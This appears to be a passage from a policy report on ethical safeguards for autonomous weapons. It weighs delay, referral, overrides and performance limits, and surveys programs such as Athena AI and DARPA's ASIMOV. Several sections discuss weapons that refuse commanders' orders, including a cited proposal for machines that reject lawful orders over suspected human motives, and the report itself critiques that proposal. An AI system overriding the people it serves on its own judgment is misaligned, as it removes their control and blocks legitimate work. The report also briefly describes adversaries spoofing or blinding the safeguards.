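That is a reduction of 83 percent, but 1.4 seconds is an average of the 85 percent of targets that wait 0.2 seconds and the 15 percent that are referred and wait 8.2. If every target stays exposed for 5 seconds, the force loses all the referred ones. A safeguard that took 1.4 seconds every time would have the same average delay and lose none. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second covers 420 meters in 1.4 seconds and almost 2.5 kilometers in 8.2.

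The slowest cases get worse when several arrive together. Suppose that 20 drones each find a target at the same moment and one officer handles the referrals in turn:

| Cases referred | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 (open country) | 2.6 seconds | 24.2 seconds |
| 12 of 20 (a town) | 31.4 seconds | 96.2 seconds |
| All 20 | 84.2 seconds | 160.2 seconds |

A commander who had tested the system in open country would be unpleasantly surprised in the town, where the software refers four times as many cases and the average delay is twelve times as long.

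*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may also be out of contact, or act faster than a commander can intervene. If jamming blocks the link half the time and the weapon holds its fire whenever it can't reach an officer, a force that refers 15 percent of cases loses 7.5 percent of its targets, compared with 50 percent if every attack needs confirmation. Referring only the hard cases therefore reduces the loss from jamming, but only if the software can tell which cases are hard, and Robert Sparrow doubted that unreliable software could.

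Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. This would be unworkable for a ship's close-in gun, but it could prevent the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza. A minimum that applied only to referred cases would be less burdensome. If the officer had to take at least 30 seconds over each of the 15 percent, the average delay would still rise from 1.4 to 4.7 seconds, and the force would lose more of its fleeting targets.

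### Offer another way to attack

A safeguard is better if it offers the commander an alternative instead of only refusing a strike, such as a smaller weapon, another angle or a later time. Arkin's governor did this when it moved the bomb's release point away from the hospital.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bomb destroys its target 90 percent of the time and a safeguard forbids its use in 10 of 100 attacks. If the force calls off those ten attacks, it destroys nine fewer targets on average. If the safeguard permits a smaller missile in six of the ten, and that missile works 70 percent of the time, the force destroys 4.2 of those targets on average, which reduces the loss from nine to 4.8.

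A staff can also do the search before the operation. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, describe a system in which people first decide how to measure ethical outcomes. A computer then simulates many possible actions and returns a few for the commander to choose from. Nobody has to judge each simulated case, so human judgment adds little delay. However, Akay and colleagues assume that good measures of things like civilian harm already exist, and finding them is most of the difficulty.

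Their method of weighting the measures also gives little weight to an outcome that hardly varies, and their own example is casualties that stay high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking the options, since such casualties don't help to separate them, but not for judging proportionality, which depends on how many civilians an attack would kill. Sometimes every option is excessive, so the commander's list should show the expected harm of each option and include the option of not attacking.

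Offering alternatives can also lead to more harm than refusing. In Arkin's simulation, a bare refusal would also have spared the people in the taxi.

### Allow recorded overrides

If people can override a safeguard, a mistaken refusal need not be final. The hard part is deciding which refusals they may set aside.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for how robots in general, such as taxis and household assistants, should refuse commands. The robot must give its reasons for refusing, and a person who overrides it must show authorization and accept liability. People would be able to override a refusal that protects only the user, or one based on law or ethics, but not if the action endangers others nearby, who cannot consent to the risk. The robot should question only some commands, since examining all of them would make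 it inefficient.

These categories conflict in a weapon. An attack that breaks the rule of proportionality is illegal, so an officer could override the refusal, but it is illegal because it endangers people nearby, which would make the refusal final. If danger to bystanders takes priority, an officer could override very little. An army would probably want officers to be able to override such refusals, at least when the software has misread the scene.

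Overrides can also become routine. An officer who has seen ten mistaken refusals may not read the reasons for the next one. Recording overrides helps detect this, provided someone knows what rate to expect. In the invented example above, the check stopped 125 strikes, of which 45 were lawful. Perfectly informed officers would override those 45, or 36 percent of the stops. If a unit overrides 90 percent, either its officers are doing so out of habit or the check works much worse there than it did in testing. A reviewer could examine a sample of the cases to find out which, but reviews need funding, and the Army stopped funding the Pentagon's civilian-harm database.

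Liability can have the opposite effect. Officers who fear blame may not correct even obvious errors, so the safeguard would make forces miss more lawful targets than its designers expected. Slavkovik and colleagues give no data on how often people would use overrides.

### Write the permitted cost into the requirement

The other designs lower the performance penalty, while a written limit makes it legible. An invented requirement for a safeguard on a drone might have four parts:

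- It adds no more than 0.5 seconds in 80 percent of cases and no more than 10 seconds in 99 percent.
- It blocks no more than 5 percent of lawful targets.
- It stops at least 80 percent of unlawful strikes.
- It meets these limits separately in open country and in towns, with and without jamming.

The safeguard in the delay budget would meet the time limits when cases arrive one at a time, but not when 20 arrive together. The check in the 1,000-detection example would only just meet the second and third limits.

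Testers can measure the penalty by replaying the same recorded scenes through the drone's software with and without the safeguard. Any difference then comes from the safeguard, not from the weather or a different pilot. If the safeguard's true rate of mistaken stops is 3 percent, testers would need several hundred scenes with lawful targets to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5 percent. Replays are cheap, but they cannot show how an enemy would adapt.

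People also have to agree on which scenes contain lawful targets, and military lawyers may disagree. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes the idea that reliability is a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. A drone that meets the 5 percent limit against tanks on a test range may fail to meet it against pickups in a market. Separate limits for each setting reduce this problem, though a contractor could still tune the software to the scenes it expects in the test.

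### Objections to cheap safeguards

A safeguard that never stops anything would meet any limit on delay or lost targets, so a buyer who considered only those limits would choose it. The requirement above therefore includes a minimum share of unlawful strikes stopped. Safeguards that reduce performance more also don't always protect better. In the survival-game simulations, methods with nearly the same score differed widely in how often they broke their limits, and in Kunduz a list of coordinates would have done more good than an elaborate program that judged proportionality.

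An adversary might also exploit the safeguard by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, that the Red Cross could help armies identify false sites, and that a conspicuous symbol is easy to watch for afterward. Once planners know a symbol is false, it is no longer unexpected and the weapon won't abort, so the trick might work a few times before it fails. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a signal that machines can read on several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Hospitals and ambulances could transmit this signal, but a wounded soldier would have no transmitter.

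Galliott and Scholz are less convincing about attacks on the weapon's sensor. They argue that a target defending itself this way is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the check is no longer needed. But an air defense battery parked beside a hospital could blind the sensor, and the patients would still need protection.

MinAI does little to address the harder problem of human shields. An enemy who puts rocket launchers among families is exploiting the law of war, which would restrain a human crew too. A machine with a fixed threshold makes this easier, because the enemy can learn how many civilians it takes to stop an attack. Referring such cases to an officer makes the outcome less predictable but delays the decision.

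Publishing a safeguard's performance loss also gives opponents a figure to attack. A legislator could quote "5 percent of lawful targets blocked" at every hearing and leave out the unlawful strikes prevented. But critics of safeguards have done well without figures, and they can exaggerate a loss that nobody has measured. Robert McNamara had a number with which to answer the charge that Washington was withholding targets in Vietnam. A better reason for caution is that an enemy could learn from the published figures that a target can safely show itself for 8 seconds. The loss is visible enough if the buyer can check it, even if the public can't.

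Some constraints should hold however much they reduce performance. The law of war does not allow soldiers to shoot people who have surrendered, even if sparing them makes the mission harder. A limit of 5 percent does not have to weaken that rule, if the limit applies to the safeguard and not to the constraint. If a surrender detector blocks 12 percent of lawful targets, the force can demand a better detector, put a person in charge of the decision, or keep the weapon away from infantry. It should not have the option of switching the detector off and sending the weapon anyway.

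### Should a weapon refuse an order?

Several of these designs let a weapon refuse a command, which some scholars want and others distrust. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that such a machine disobeys its user but not its developers, and treats this as real disobedience from the user's point of view. In an army, the refusal would usually enforce an earlier order from someone more senior.

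In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard make an ambitious case for machines that can refuse orders. They compare refusal to the mechanism that stops an aircraft from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. They argue that because the law already requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, future commanders will have to use machines that question orders, and will have to respect the machines' refusals. To avoid adding confusion in battle, they would divide the work among several systems, each making one determination.

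Grimal and Pollard's proposal goes well beyond enforcing the law, because the machine would also look for human flaws such as revenge or self-preservation and could reject a lawful order if it found one. No commander could estimate in advance how many lawful attacks that would block. The comparison with aircraft can also count against the proposal, as they acknowledge in a note, because a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

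In a 2026 essay in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel raises a problem that would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. If an officer orders an unlawful strike and the weapon refuses, the civilians survive, but the officer has not chosen to obey the law. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither compliance nor violation. He thinks the problem gets worse as refusal systems take on a more explicitly legal purpose, because the user has less room to comply deliberately.

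This is a good reason for investigators to ask why the officer gave the order even if the weapon refused it, and the log would help them. It is a weaker reason to leave the safeguard out, since the people in the target area care more about surviving than about the officer's agency. The design also affects how much agency people keep. A commander who loads a no-strike list before a mission has deliberately acted to obey the law, and an officer who reads a refusal and decides not to override it has made a choice. A program that silently corrects every order leaves them the least room to make such decisions.

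The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford is concerned with restraint beyond what the law demands. A soldier sometimes spares an enemy whom the law of war would allow them to kill, but a weapon that followed the rules perfectly might never do so. None of the six designs fixes this, because they only block forbidden attacks. A person who reviews high-stakes cases could still choose mercy.

### What armed forces have bought or tested

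At an international Red Cross conference in Geneva in October 2024, the Australian researcher Kate Conroy said that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than people do. She said the obstacle was a "lack of investment and interest in control mechanisms" (Conroy, 2024, *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*), and that militaries generally don't want their options unreasonably limited. She thought stricter use of existing legal reviews would be the easiest improvement, while tools that show commanders an up-to-date picture of the civilians around a target would be difficult and expensive. She also said that governments set the requirements for weapons, so they could demand better protection if they wanted it.

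The public record broadly fits her account:

| Design | What armed forces have done |
|---|---|
| Check before the mission | The US military routinely uses no-strike lists |
| Enforce a few prohibitions | Australia funded software that warns operators; no known weapon aborts a strike as MinAI would |
| Refer high-stakes cases | US collateral damage review sends difficult strikes to higher levels |
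| Offer another way to attack | US analysts change the warhead, fuze or angle during planning |
| Allow recorded overrides | No public example for an ethical check |
| Write the permitted cost into the requirement | No public example |

Armed forces have thus mostly adopted these designs as staff procedures, and seldom as software inside a weapon.

Athena AI, an Australian program that labels what a camera captures, is the military system most similar to MinAI. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how it warns an operator about signs of surrender, protected symbols, noncombatants and injured people. The government-funded project drew on Galliott and Scholz's ideas from its start in 2018 and made "improved ethical decision making" one of its technical measures of success. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios, and workshops with philosophers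 and lawyers produced a 70-page framework that the team reviews every six months. Roberson and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, don't say how much time or money this work added.

Athena AI (2023) listed the Australian Army's headquarters and Dismounted Combat Program among its key customers but did not say what they had bought. Its chief executive, Stephen Bornstein, told Inside Unmanned Systems in *Eyes at the Edge* that the software enables a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius, and that a human must still authorize the attack.

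Warnings of this kind take little away from performance, but operators may ignore them. In an experiment funded by the Australian Army, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short videos each (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets controlled a simulated remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some videos had labels like Athena's, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly.

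In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report that they showed the first 54 cadets clear footage. They suspected that these cadets hadn't needed the labels, so they showed darker, blurrier videos to the other 27. The labels still had no significant effect, though with so few cadets, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

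Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own judgment of what they saw, especially after a briefing that the labels could be wrong. In one set of clear videos, estimates from the published model put their correct choices at about 93 percent when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, so correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. A safeguard that blocked the shot until the cadet overrode it might have prevented more of them, but the experiment tested only advice.

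The Pentagon's research agency has meanwhile tried to make ethical performance measurable. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) asked for proposals for a 24-month project to develop benchmarks for autonomous weapons. The benchmarks would rate how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is to handle it. DARPA wanted something like the readiness levels that engineers have used for new technology since the 1970s, based on the Pentagon's five AI principles. It would judge the benchmarks themselves in three ways:

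- **Coverage** is the share of situations and systems that the benchmark can evaluate.
- **Repeatability** is how much the score changes when the situation changes slightly.
- **Compactness** is how few measurements the benchmark needs while keeping 90 percent of its earlier coverage.

The program does not build weapons or write their software. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including CoVar, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* puts CoVar's contract at $8 million. The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

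DARPA's program page for ASIMOV describes only its aims, and there are no published results under that name. The agency also funded REBAR, the benchmark that showed a simulated drone marking targets near bystanders, so this kind of work can produce usable scores.

An ASIMOV benchmark would help a buyer see how well a weapon behaves, but none of its three criteria requires comparing the same weapon with and without a safeguard. DARPA's call for proposals states that recent programs performed better when their designers explicitly included military values, but it gives no figures.
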